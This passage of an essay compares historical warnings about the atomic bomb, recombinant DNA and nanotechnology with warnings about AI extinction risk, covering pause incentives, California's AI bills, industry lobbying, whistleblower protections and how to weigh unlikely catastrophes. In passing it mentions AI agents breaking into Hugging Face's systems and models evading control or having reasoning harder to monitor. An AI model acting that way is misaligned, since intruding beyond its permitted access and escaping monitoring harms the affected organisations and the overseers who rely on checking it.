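Pausing is also better in the third row, even without enforcement. Building always adds 4 to A's sales, so it stops being worthwhile once it adds more than 4 to A's expected losses. A company that thinks its own model might kill everyone therefore can't justify building it just by pointing to a rival. It also has to believe that its project adds little to the danger, or that having a careful company in the lead makes everyone safer. Anthropic usually argues the latter.

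In the last row, the catastrophe is so complete that a second project could hardly make it worse. Company A wants to pause if B pauses and to build if B builds. Here each company mainly needs confidence that the other will pause, so inspection could be enough without a fine.

A common funder can both monitor an agreement and penalise those who break it, as NIH did when it made its guidelines a condition of grants. Agreements are also more likely to hold when few parties are involved. If each party independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all of them keep it is 81 per cent with two parties and 35 per cent with ten. Few companies can train the most advanced AI models, which should make an agreement easier than it was for biologists. But those companies have no common funder, and competition law may discourage rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

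### From Germany to China

The physicists who started the American bomb project feared that Germany was ahead. They could not inspect German laboratories or penalise German physicists, and they thought coming second to Hitler would be catastrophic. Under those assumptions, building the bomb was the better choice.

But the argument that a rival might get there first should no longer apply once the rival drops out. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on the bomb. Almost everyone else stayed. Byrnes was soon defending the bomb as a way to manage the Russians, though they had not been the reason for building it. Franck's committee also expected other countries to build bombs, but treated this as a reason to seek an agreement before a race began.

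American officials now make the argument about China. In a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times*, Vice-President Vance wondered whether China would pause if America did, and feared that if it didn't, people would end up subject to Chinese AI. Two months later the White House published its AI plan, titled *Winning the Race*. Such statements give Chinese officials reason to expect that America will not pause, which strengthens the same argument in Beijing.

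Neither government can fine the other, so an agreement would depend on verification. Verification may be easier than it would have been for the technologies Joy feared, because training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in large buildings. It will become harder if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

Companies also use the argument about one another. Common Dreams quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who attributed continued development to commercial incentives and a belief in a race with "less responsible AI developers". The argument is weaker between American companies, because one government could restrain them all at once. The race with China then becomes the reason for not asking the government to restrain them.

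### When genetic engineering became a business

In July 1974 nobody was selling anything made with recombinant DNA. The biologists who signed Berg's letter risked losing time and priority, but few of them had money at stake. That November, Stanford and the University of California applied to patent Cohen and Boyer's cloning method, just before the one-year deadline that American law set after publication. In April 1976 Boyer and Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, founded Genentech to make drugs with the method.

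Competition to make insulin in bacteria soon tested the rules. The competitors were Genentech, a team at Harvard and another at Boyer's own university. In 1977 the team at Boyer's university used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the clones and started again. The Harvard team took its work to a British military laboratory because the guidelines required the highest containment for human genes. Genentech avoided that requirement by assembling its genes from chemicals, which the guidelines treated more leniently, and announced human insulin in 1978. Scientific rivalry alone might have produced the same behaviour, since the university teams also wanted to be first, although the field had stopped work on request in 1974.

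The bills of 1977 would have brought private laboratories under federal rules. One, from Senator Edward Kennedy, proposed an independent national commission to regulate all recombinant DNA research. Universities and the American Society for Microbiology led the lobbying against it, arguing that the danger had been exaggerated and that a commission would stifle research. The new industry helped them mainly by producing results. That November, Berg and the president of the National Academy of Sciences told a Senate subcommittee that researchers funded by Genentech had just used bacteria to make somatostatin, a human hormone. This gave senators a benefit to weigh against the hypothetical risk of an epidemic.

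After the bills failed, NIH invited companies in 1980 to follow its guidelines voluntarily. Genentech went public that October, and Boyer's shares were worth more than $60 million by the end of the first day. The patent, granted in December, eventually earned the two universities about $255 million.

Evidence that the research was safe also accumulated over those years, so we can't be sure that the rules were relaxed because of money. But a committee asking for a halt in 1980 would have faced opposition from shareholders and patent holders, and one of its most useful signatories would have been rich, with a company to protect. The AI researchers of 2023 were in roughly that position from the start. By 2025 the American AI market had revenue of about $41 billion a year, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

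### California's two bills

The clearest test of the AI industry's influence on a rule was in California. In August 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required safety testing (Brice, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, 2024). Developers would also have had to be able to switch off models under their control and to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). A new state board would have overseen the work.

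When it seemed that California's AI bill might become law, the technology industry began what Brice calls an intense lobbying campaign. OpenAI opposed the bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). Hinton and Bengio supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

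Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state. He objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models and might give the public a "false sense of security". His objection is reasonable because a smaller model could also be dangerous.

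It does not fully explain the veto, however, because exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to very large models. The two bills differ mainly in what they require of developers. Under SB 53, developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send the state assessments of catastrophic risk, and report serious safety incidents (Mayer Brown, 2025). California kept these duties, which mostly produce information, but dropped the requirement for a way to switch models off and the board to supervise developers, which companies had most reason to resist.

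Anthropic supported SB 53, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and three others opposed it unless legislators amended it. The industry was divided even over this milder bill. Newsom may have found it easier to sign a bill that one leading developer openly supported.

### Lobbying and elections

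AI companies have since spent much more on politics. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI almost doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company.

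According to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying that quarter, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, bringing their total since the start of 2024 to about $37 million. The increase coincided with the summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation, when Congress was most likely to act.

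Elections attracted larger sums, with AI developers, executives and investors giving more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry before the 2026 midterms, by Campaign Legal Center's count. Much of it went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they act independently of candidates. One of two competing networks, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The other, Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) identifies Leading the Future's main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million.

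Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

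The networks then became cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. The most they spent in a close race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

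This record counts against Campaign Legal Center's claim that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. But elections are only one use of the money, and their results are a poor measure of its effect on a complicated bill. A lobbyist who wants to block a law only has to keep legislators from agreeing on one. In *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*, Public Citizen complained in September that all American protections were voluntary and that no agency could investigate serious AI incidents. Lobbying may have helped keep things that way, although the parties also had disagreements of their own.

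### Do the rules protect the companies that ask for them?

Critics of Anthropic think its support for regulation serves its own interests. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) quotes the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis, who told the New York Post, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." If an audit costs $5 million, for example, a company with revenue of $10 billion pays 0.05 per cent of its revenue, while one with revenue of $50 million pays 10 per cent.

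The California bills were poorly suited to this purpose because both exempted small developers. SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and it puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A newcomer would not face those duties until it passed both thresholds. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both. The charge would be stronger against a rule without such thresholds, or one that wrote an established company's own practices into law.

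Anthropic's support for regulation also fits the payoff table. A company that wants to pause, but only if its rivals do, has a good reason to want a law that binds them all, though a company that merely wants to burden its rivals might ask for the same law. Outsiders can learn more about a company's motive from the details of the law it proposes, such as who is exempt and whether the company itself would be restricted.

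According to Sledge, Anthropic's $40 million went to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that it not be spent on elections. Earle describes the money less precisely, as donations to a super PAC. Anthropic's chief executive separately gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

Opponents of regulation have interests too. A single national rulebook would save developers from complying with fifty sets of state rules, and a weak one would also override the stricter state rules.

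### What speaking can cost an insider

Employers can penalise people who give warnings. Groves looked for grounds to prosecute Szilard, but a modern company can use a contract. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or lose nearly $2 million in vested shares. Sayidali and colleagues recount that he refused to sign, and that after journalists reported the terms, OpenAI told former employees it would not enforce such promises.

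Kokotajlo was one of the thirteen people who published the "right to warn" letter that June. Eleven had worked at OpenAI or still did, and two came from Google DeepMind. Six left off their names. They asked companies for four commitments:

- not to ban or punish criticism about risks;
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to support open criticism, as long as employees protected trade secrets;
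- not to retaliate against people who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The last was the most demanding, because it would have let employees judge when the other channels had failed. A company could reasonably fear that an aggrieved employee would release secrets too soon. The signatories replied that a company could prevent this by giving employees a channel that worked.

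In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had allowed to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), Korbak was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job.

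Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the other allegations they had heard in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking a story about models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, and said the leak had damaged their own work. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over limits on such models, and wrote that board members and senior executives knew this. Wang had opened a sensitive message in an executive's inbox. She said she had been given access for recruiting, had asked for that access to be removed, and had reported the mistake within minutes.

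OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that they had done so more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, the company wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." It also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including continued access for outside auditors and keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

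Outsiders cannot tell which account is accurate, because OpenAI has not published the details of any breach and the researchers' letter is their own defence. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including safety staff. But the dismissals can silence others even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who do not know what they may share will hold back even what is allowed. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, which would help under either account.

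### What the law protects

In California, SB 53 now bars AI developers from adopting or enforcing contracts that stop covered employees from disclosing a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals such a danger or breach. If they show in court that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Without this shift in the burden of proof, hardly anyone can prove retaliation, as Sayidali and colleagues point out.

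Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the act with requiring secure reporting channels and telling employees about their rights. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The act covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon worked on pretraining, so a court might well have decided that the act didn't cover him.

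The act also specifies who may receive a disclosure: the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. Neither METR nor the public is on the list, so the act probably would not have protected Korbak's conversations or Coxon's posts. It gives employees much less than the "right to warn" signatories wanted. An official who receives a report in confidence can investigate it, but other researchers cannot check the claim or publicly support it the way Coxon's colleagues did within hours.

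Elsewhere in the United States, employees mostly depend on general laws that protect reports of illegal conduct. Senators introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025, and in August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the pending proposals. Until such a law passes, an engineer outside California who thinks a lawful project is too dangerous must either rely on the employer's goodwill or have enough money to quit.

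## Were the warnings that were heeded the ones that deserved it?

The US government acted on Szilard's 1939 warning of a German atomic bomb, and biologists acted on Berg's 1974 warning about altered bacteria, but neither harm occurred. In 1945 officials rejected the Chicago scientists' warning of an arms race, which began within a few years. These outcomes alone don't show that the people in power heeded the wrong warnings. They could judge a warning only by what they knew at the time, and sometimes a harm fails to occur because somebody took precautions.

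### How the dangers turned out

In 1942 the German army concluded that nobody could build an atomic bomb in time to affect the war, and it handed the research to a civilian council. Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues continued reactor experiments until the spring of 1945 but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Szilard had overestimated them, though he had good reason to worry in 1939, when Germany had a secret fission project and control of Czechoslovakia's uranium mines. The secrecy campaign may have helped keep the Germans behind, in which case the warning prevented some of the danger it described.

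Szilard's forecast of an arms race was much more accurate. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by the mid-1980s the two countries together held more than 60,000 warheads. His fear that someone would smuggle a bomb into an American city has not come true, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. But Truman might not have prevented the arms race by granting the petition, because Soviet physicists had been working on a bomb since 1943, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project.

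In the fifty years since Asilomar, nobody has traced an epidemic to the kind of accident Berg's committee feared. In 1979 scientists at NIH tested one of those fears by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into weakened *E. coli* and giving the live bacteria to mice. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. Deliberate misuse did occur, however. The Soviet weapons programme made disease-causing bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which was close to the first type of experiment the committee had asked biologists to defer.

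Joy thought engineers would probably learn to build molecular assemblers within twenty years. None had been built when that period ended in 2020, and no artificial replicator has threatened the living world. The engineered plague he feared has not happened either, but biologists have become much better at altering microbes, so its absence so far is less reassuring. His fear of intelligent machines is now part of the dispute over AI.

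That dispute remains open. The signatories of the 2023 statement gave no date for extinction, so three years of survival are only weak evidence against them. Jacob Coxon left himself more open to being discredited when he wrote that AI's developers feared extinction might happen by the end of the decade. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists arguments from both sides. One is that the first serious failure may be fatal, so nobody can learn to control AI by trial and error. Another is that people's fear of AI comes from fiction and culture rather than an assessment of the risk. Waiting is a poor way to choose between these arguments, because if the first is correct, the decisive evidence will arrive too late to use.

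### False alarm or successful precaution?

When a predicted harm does not occur, it may have been unlikely all along, or people may have prevented it. In the 1990s, programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Some people now remember the "Y2K" problem as a false alarm, while many of the programmers say the repairs worked.

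One way to test whether a warning deserved to be heeded is to look at places that took fewer precautions. Some countries, including Italy, spent far less on Y2K than others and also had few failures. This suggests that the bigger spenders wasted some of their money, but the countries that spent less also benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already repaired.

Recombinant DNA allows a better comparison because NIH relaxed its rules in stages from the end of 1978. Biologists were soon doing most of the previously restricted experiments in ordinary laboratories, and no epidemic followed. The strict containment of 1976 therefore probably had little to do with the good safety record. The comparison does not cover the most dangerous microbes, for which laboratories kept strict precautions. For the rest, Berg's warning was a false alarm in the sense that the harm would not have occurred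 even without strict containment, although he could not have known this in 1974.

Researchers can't make this kind of comparison for extinction. If governments restricted AI and humanity survived, supporters would credit the restrictions and opponents would call them a waste. Nobody could settle the argument, because there would be no second Earth without the restrictions to compare against. Researchers can only compare smaller outcomes, such as how often models evade control with and without a particular safeguard.

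### How small a chance is worth acting on?

Huw Price argues in reply to *Nature* that a worse disaster deserves attention at a lower probability. He suggests the slogan "Big bang, low bar" and quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that institutions already accept more of one kind of error to avoid a worse kind. An emergency room admits many patients who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because sending home someone who did have one could kill them. A criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

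Dividing the cost of a precaution by the size of the harm gives the right threshold only if the precaution prevents the whole harm, as refusing to make mirror bacteria would. Most precautions prevent only part of it, so they are worth taking when

*probability of the harm* × *loss the precaution would avoid* > *cost of the precaution*

Suppose that a wave of fires would cost the battery firm and its customers $500 million. Halting southern sales would cost $2 million and prevent 80 per cent of that loss, or $400 million. A printed caution would cost $50,000 and prevent 10 per cent, or $50 million. The halt is worth its cost if the chance of such a wave is above 0.5 per cent, and the caution if it is above 0.1 per cent. The table shows the expected gain from each.

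| Chance of the fires | Halting sales | Printing a caution |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +$2,000,000 | +$450,000 |
| 0.3% | −$800,000 | +$100,000 |
| 0.05% | −$1,800,000 | −$25,000 |

At 0.3 per cent, the directors would be right to refuse the engineer's request and wrong to do nothing.

Two people can accept this rule and still disagree about what to do, because they estimate the risk differently. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its rocket seals argued for hours that the cold made a launch too dangerous. Suppose, counting only money, that a delay would have cost $10 million and avoided a $3 billion loss. Delay was worthwhile if the cold added more than one chance in 300 of disaster. Price notes that NASA's managers aimed for a total risk of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at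 about 1 in 100. Someone who believed the managers' figure would have launched, but the engineers' figure was reason to look much harder at the cold.

The decisions of 1939 and 1974 look better when the rule is applied to what people knew at the time than when they are judged by their outcomes. Suppose that avoiding a German bomb was worth $1 billion to the United States, surely too low a figure, and that the first $6,000 of research had one chance in a thousand of securing that benefit. The grant was then worth making if the chance of a German bomb was above 0.6 per cent, and in 1939 a reasonable official would have put it higher. Berg's committee asked for a delay of some months in two types of experiment, so a small chance of an epidemic was enough to justify the request.

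The case for Joy's request is weaker. Permanent relinquishment would have meant giving up many medicines and other products, and it would have avoided only part of the danger, because people could have continued in secret. A government could reasonably reject it and still fund research into the danger. The petition of 1945 is harder to judge, because Truman's advisers believed that delay would lead to more deaths in the war. But a warning can deserve a hearing even if its request doesn't deserve to succeed. Reading the petition would have taken the president a few minutes, and the officials who held it until August denied it that hearing.

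### Can an invented probability justify anything?

The same arithmetic produces large numbers for extinction. If the risk of extinction from AI is 5 per cent, a measure that removes one-thousandth of that risk would save, on average, 400,000 of the world's eight billion people. If the true risk is a thousand times lower, the measure would still save 400.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to arguments of this form in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). His main target is longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the very distant future. Its defenders sometimes respond to doubts about a claim by saying it deserves at least a small probability, then multiply that probability by an immense benefit. Thorstad quotes a blogger who gives a 0.01 per cent chance to a future containing 10⁵² happy people. Cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰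 would then be worth 10²⁸ lives, although the blogger offers no new evidence that such a future is likely.

Thorstad replies that anyone can invent a scenario with high stakes, such as a dictator who tortures every living being for a very long time. If every scenario someone described had a 1 per cent probability, the worst one would always take priority. There are countless incompatible stories about the future, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. Adding assumptions also makes a story less likely. One that needs four independent claims, each with a 10 per cent chance of being true, has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

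The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad criticises, answered that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so Thorstad cannot treat his own starting point as correct until someone proves otherwise. Chappell also thinks that refusing to assign any probability is in practice the same as assigning zero.

Thorstad's objection has less force against warnings about AI than against claims about 10⁵² people, because the calculation above counts only people already alive and the 5 per cent figure is the typical estimate of AI researchers, though still only their opinion. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, comments on a model in which humanity survives if any one of several layers of protection holds. He argues that someone with no idea how strong the layers are should put the chance of disaster higher than a simple reading suggests, because of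 how the layers relate to one another. For example, if each of four layers has an even chance of failing, all four fail about 6 per cent of the time if they fail independently, but 50 per cent of the time if a single cause defeats them all together. A person could calculate either number without knowing anything about AI. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, nonetheless defends the use of such probabilities in policy in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*.

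Thorstad's point about competing stories matters most when someone has to choose a precaution. An opponent of a pause can say that pausing carries a 1 per cent chance of letting a hostile state build the most powerful AI first, with results as bad as extinction. Price's rule then lowers the bar for both dangers and does not help choose between them. In 1939, fear of a German bomb was a good reason to start work on an American one, but the American bomb created a different danger. People who face two possible catastrophes have to argue about which is more likely and which one the precaution would reduce.

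### The fear of raising a false alarm

If Price is right, insiders should often warn of harms that will probably never happen. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants to test whether people are willing to give such warnings.

In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5 per cent chance that a deadly new virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, money that would be wasted if the virus never came. Half would have to give their names and half could stay anonymous, but all were told that decision-makers would listen. On a scale from 1 to 7, the named group was less willing to warn on average (4.56, compared with 5.25 in the anonymous group) and more concerned about blame (4.12, compared with 2.90).

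Other studies compared an unlikely disaster with a likely but smaller one. In one, participants imagined a storm with either a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million people or a 99 per cent chance of killing one million, so the expected deaths were almost equal. In another, 500 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences considered two AI risks that were equally important to prepare for.

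| Participants | What they rated | Unlikely, severe harm | Likely, smaller harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 539 Americans | Willingness to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously | 3.67 | 3.24 |
| The same 539 | Fear of blame | 4.39 | 3.65 |
| 500 AI researchers | Worry about criticism for warning | 3.56 | 2.96 |

Nearly 500 elected local officials also favoured anonymity more when the loss they had to announce was unlikely, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. All these participants were imagining giving a warning, and someone with a real career at stake might be more frightened or more determined.

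Their fear seems justified. Caviola and colleagues found that people, including judges and lawyers, considered a decision to warn less justifiable if the harm did not occur. Psychologists call this outcome bias, and it would lead someone to condemn Berg for a letter they would have praised after an epidemic. Price (2022) adds in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that scientists who investigate novel catastrophes may lose standing because the work requires them to speculate and hold unconventional views.

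Participants were more willing to warn when objective evidence supported them or when others had already warned. If the harm did not occur, people put less blame on warners who had said how unlikely it was. Caviola and colleagues recommend official channels through which experts can warn anonymously while still giving their reasons and qualifications. Institutions could also regularly ask experts to list every risk they see, however speculative, so that nobody has to volunteer a warning. Hundreds of people signed the extinction statement together, so none of them had to warn alone.

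### How often should anyone cry wolf?

Katja Grace, who studied both Szilard and Asilomar, has written an essay defending people who raise alarms that come to nothing. She points out that the boy in the fable lied about wolves, but people now use "crying wolf" for any alarm that turns out to have been unnecessary. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to an alarm, then by the threshold rule it is worth responding when the chance of an attack is at least 1 per cent. At that threshold, the shepherds would respond to ninety-nine false alarms for each real attack.

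One reader replied that the shepherd may find the flock worth a hundred trips up the hill and the neighbours only ten, so the neighbours will stop coming sooner. The AI companies are in the neighbours' position if they would bear most of the cost of a pause but only part of the harm from a disaster.

False alarms made people less willing to follow weather warnings in a University of Washington experiment described by PreventionWeb. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that giving a probability with the warning increased both trust and compliance. So people can tolerate some false alarms if the forecaster didn't present the storm as certain.

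Grace wants the public to record and score people's predictions instead of denouncing every alarm that comes to nothing. Scoring works well for weather forecasts but takes much longer for rare disasters. If someone warns of 200 unrelated dangers and correctly gives each a 1 per cent chance, there is still about a 13 per cent chance that none will occur. Two hundred warnings without a disaster would therefore not prove that the person exaggerates.

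Judging warnings by their outcomes works even less well for the end of the world. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) collected 79 predictions of climate apocalypse made since 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 had passed their dates, and all 48 had failed. About 43 per cent of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty, and those forecasts tended to be easier to find online. Rode observed that people can only see a truly apocalyptic forecast fail, since nobody would be left to record a success. Survivors would therefore see a perfect record of failure whether the warnings were foolish or sensible. But forecasters who gave a date without admitting doubt, and then saw it pass, were overconfident.

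Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81 per cent of their predictions, compared with less than half for other forecasters. eceee's *The real reason some scientists downplay the risks of climate change* reports that the evidence does not support the common charge that climate scientists exaggerate. Rode and Fischbeck advise experts to earn trust by making smaller forecasts that can be checked sooner. An AI researcher could, for example, predict which safeguards next year's models will evade.

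### The Cassandra coefficient

In their 2017 book *Warnings*, Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R. P. Eddy, who runs an intelligence firm, tried to help officials pick out the good warnings. They studied experts whose accurate warnings officials had ignored, including a hurricane researcher who foresaw the flooding of New Orleans and an analyst who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud. They call such people Cassandras, after the Trojan princess in Greek myth who could see the future but whom no one believed.

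They derived a "Cassandra coefficient" from these cases, with 24 factors in four groups covering the warning, the decision-makers, the warner and the critics. According to The Washington Times (2017), the user scores each group high, medium, low or absent. Garber (2017), in a review of *Warnings*, notes that this method depends on an analyst's subjective judgement, not a formula. The table applies the coefficient to Joy's essay, using Clarke's explanation in a Big Think interview.

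| Group | Signs of a neglected Cassandra | Joy in 2000 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The disaster has never happened, sounds absurd or would require enormous changes | All three applied to runaway replicators | High |
| Decision-makers | Nobody is clearly in charge, or leaders have other plans or cannot follow the science | Nobody could enforce relinquishment, and Clinton was expanding nanotechnology | High |
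| Warner | A recognised expert relies on data, feels obliged to speak and has not predicted disasters before | Joy felt obliged to speak and was no habitual alarmist, but his expertise was in computing and he had forecasts instead of data | Medium |
| Critics | They reject the warning without refuting its data, or have a stake in rejecting it | Some ridiculed Joy, while others argued about chemistry and society | Medium |

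Joy rates as a fairly promising Cassandra, though the assemblers he expected have not appeared. His high scores show why officials might ignore him even if he was right, but they are not evidence that he was. A warning of an alien invasion would also score high on both, because an invasion has never happened, sounds absurd and is nobody's job to prevent.

The other two groups bear more directly on whether a warning is true. Clarke considers the warner the most important, and in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* he describes Cassandras as people who hand their data to other experts and challenge them to find a mistake. This is a useful test, and Joy did poorly on it because he had no measurements to hand over. In 1939 Szilard had the neutron counts from Columbia and Paris. But experts can confirm a warner's data and still disagree about the disaster the warner infers from them.

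The more basic criticism is that Clarke and Eddy fitted their factors to warnings they already knew to be right. Clarke's summary in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* describes case studies of experts whose accurate predictions went unheeded. A reader commented below the article that he could start a blog for every large city, predict an economic collapse in each, and be right about a few, but that nobody should then call him a genius.

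Suppose experts give 1,000 alarming warnings, of which 10 are true, and a checklist picks out 90 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones. It selects 9 true warnings and 198 false ones, so about 4 per cent of the warnings it selects are true. Someone who tested it only on the 10 true warnings would report that it works nine times out of ten. The selected warnings would still be worth investigating if that were cheap, but they would be a poor basis for expensive action.

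The coefficient may not identify even the cases it was derived from. In *Book review* (2018), Bayesian Investor, a professional investor, applied it to the Madoff warnings and scored the warning low, the decision-makers moderate, the warner high and the critics low. He concluded that the method would have given the warnings fairly low priority. Clarke and Eddy would probably have scored the case differently, which shows how much the result depends on who does the scoring.

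He also doubts the book's example of Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst who warned in 2007 that Citigroup was paying out more than it earned. Kirkus Reviews' *Warnings* reports that the book treats her as a perfect modern Cassandra, but he says that thousands of equally competent people warn about one company or another, and that their good and bad warnings look too similar to tell apart.

Whitney's next famous warning supports him. In December 2010 she predicted that American cities and counties would default on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, and said people would need to worry about it within twelve months. Investors withdrew some $14 billion from municipal bond funds in about six weeks. A year later there had been two big defaults, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Municipal bonds thrive after predictions of disaster* (2011). Despite its headline, Fortune's *Meredith Whitney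 was right* (2012) put total defaults at $2.6 billion by March 2012. The coefficient might have helped here, since Whitney had little experience of municipal finance and had already predicted one disaster. But an official who trusted her because she had been right about Citigroup would have been badly misled.

### Which warnings people remember

When officials dismiss a warning and the disaster then happens, investigators look for someone who saw it coming, so people remember the warning. If nothing happens, people usually forget it. A warning that was heeded in time may leave no disaster to investigate, and one that an insider was too frightened to give leaves no record. Anyone who learns about warnings from famous examples will therefore tend to overestimate how often warnings are true and how often officials are wrong to dismiss them.

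Researchers who study intelligence agencies have a similar problem. Proctor (2025), in a review of *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, recalls two scholars' complaint that case studies in their field concentrate on failures such as Pearl Harbor and neglect successes. The book tries to correct this with sixteen recent cases that include both failures and successes.

All four warnings compared here are famous. Historians study Szilard's 1934 patent because fission turned out to exist; otherwise it would be a curiosity, like the work of other inventors who worried about devices that never functioned. Biologists remember Asilomar partly because it is a flattering example of scientists governing themselves, while few remember Beckwith's 1969 press conference. Joy was already well known, and the AI statements are recent. Because the sample includes only famous warnings, it can show how a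 warning succeeds or fails but not what proportion of warnings deserve to succeed.

People forget reassurances too. *Don't Worry*, on aleph.se, quotes a press article from about two years before the Manhattan Project began. The article told readers not to worry about a chain reaction in uranium, because the reaction in a French experiment had died out safely. The French researchers had cautioned that their result might hold only for their own arrangement, a mass of uranium under water, but the article reported that most scientists thought it very likely true in general. Anyone who counts past false alarms should also count mistaken reassurances like this one.

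A fairer sample would require recording every warning before anyone knew whether it would come true. Clarke and Eddy propose a National Warning Office in the White House to look for dangers that no department is handling. Bayesian Investor thinks the office is cheap enough to try, but sees little sign that it would make much difference. It might be more useful if it also published the warnings it rejected, with its reasons and an estimate of how likely each was to come true. After twenty years, researchers could check how many of them had.
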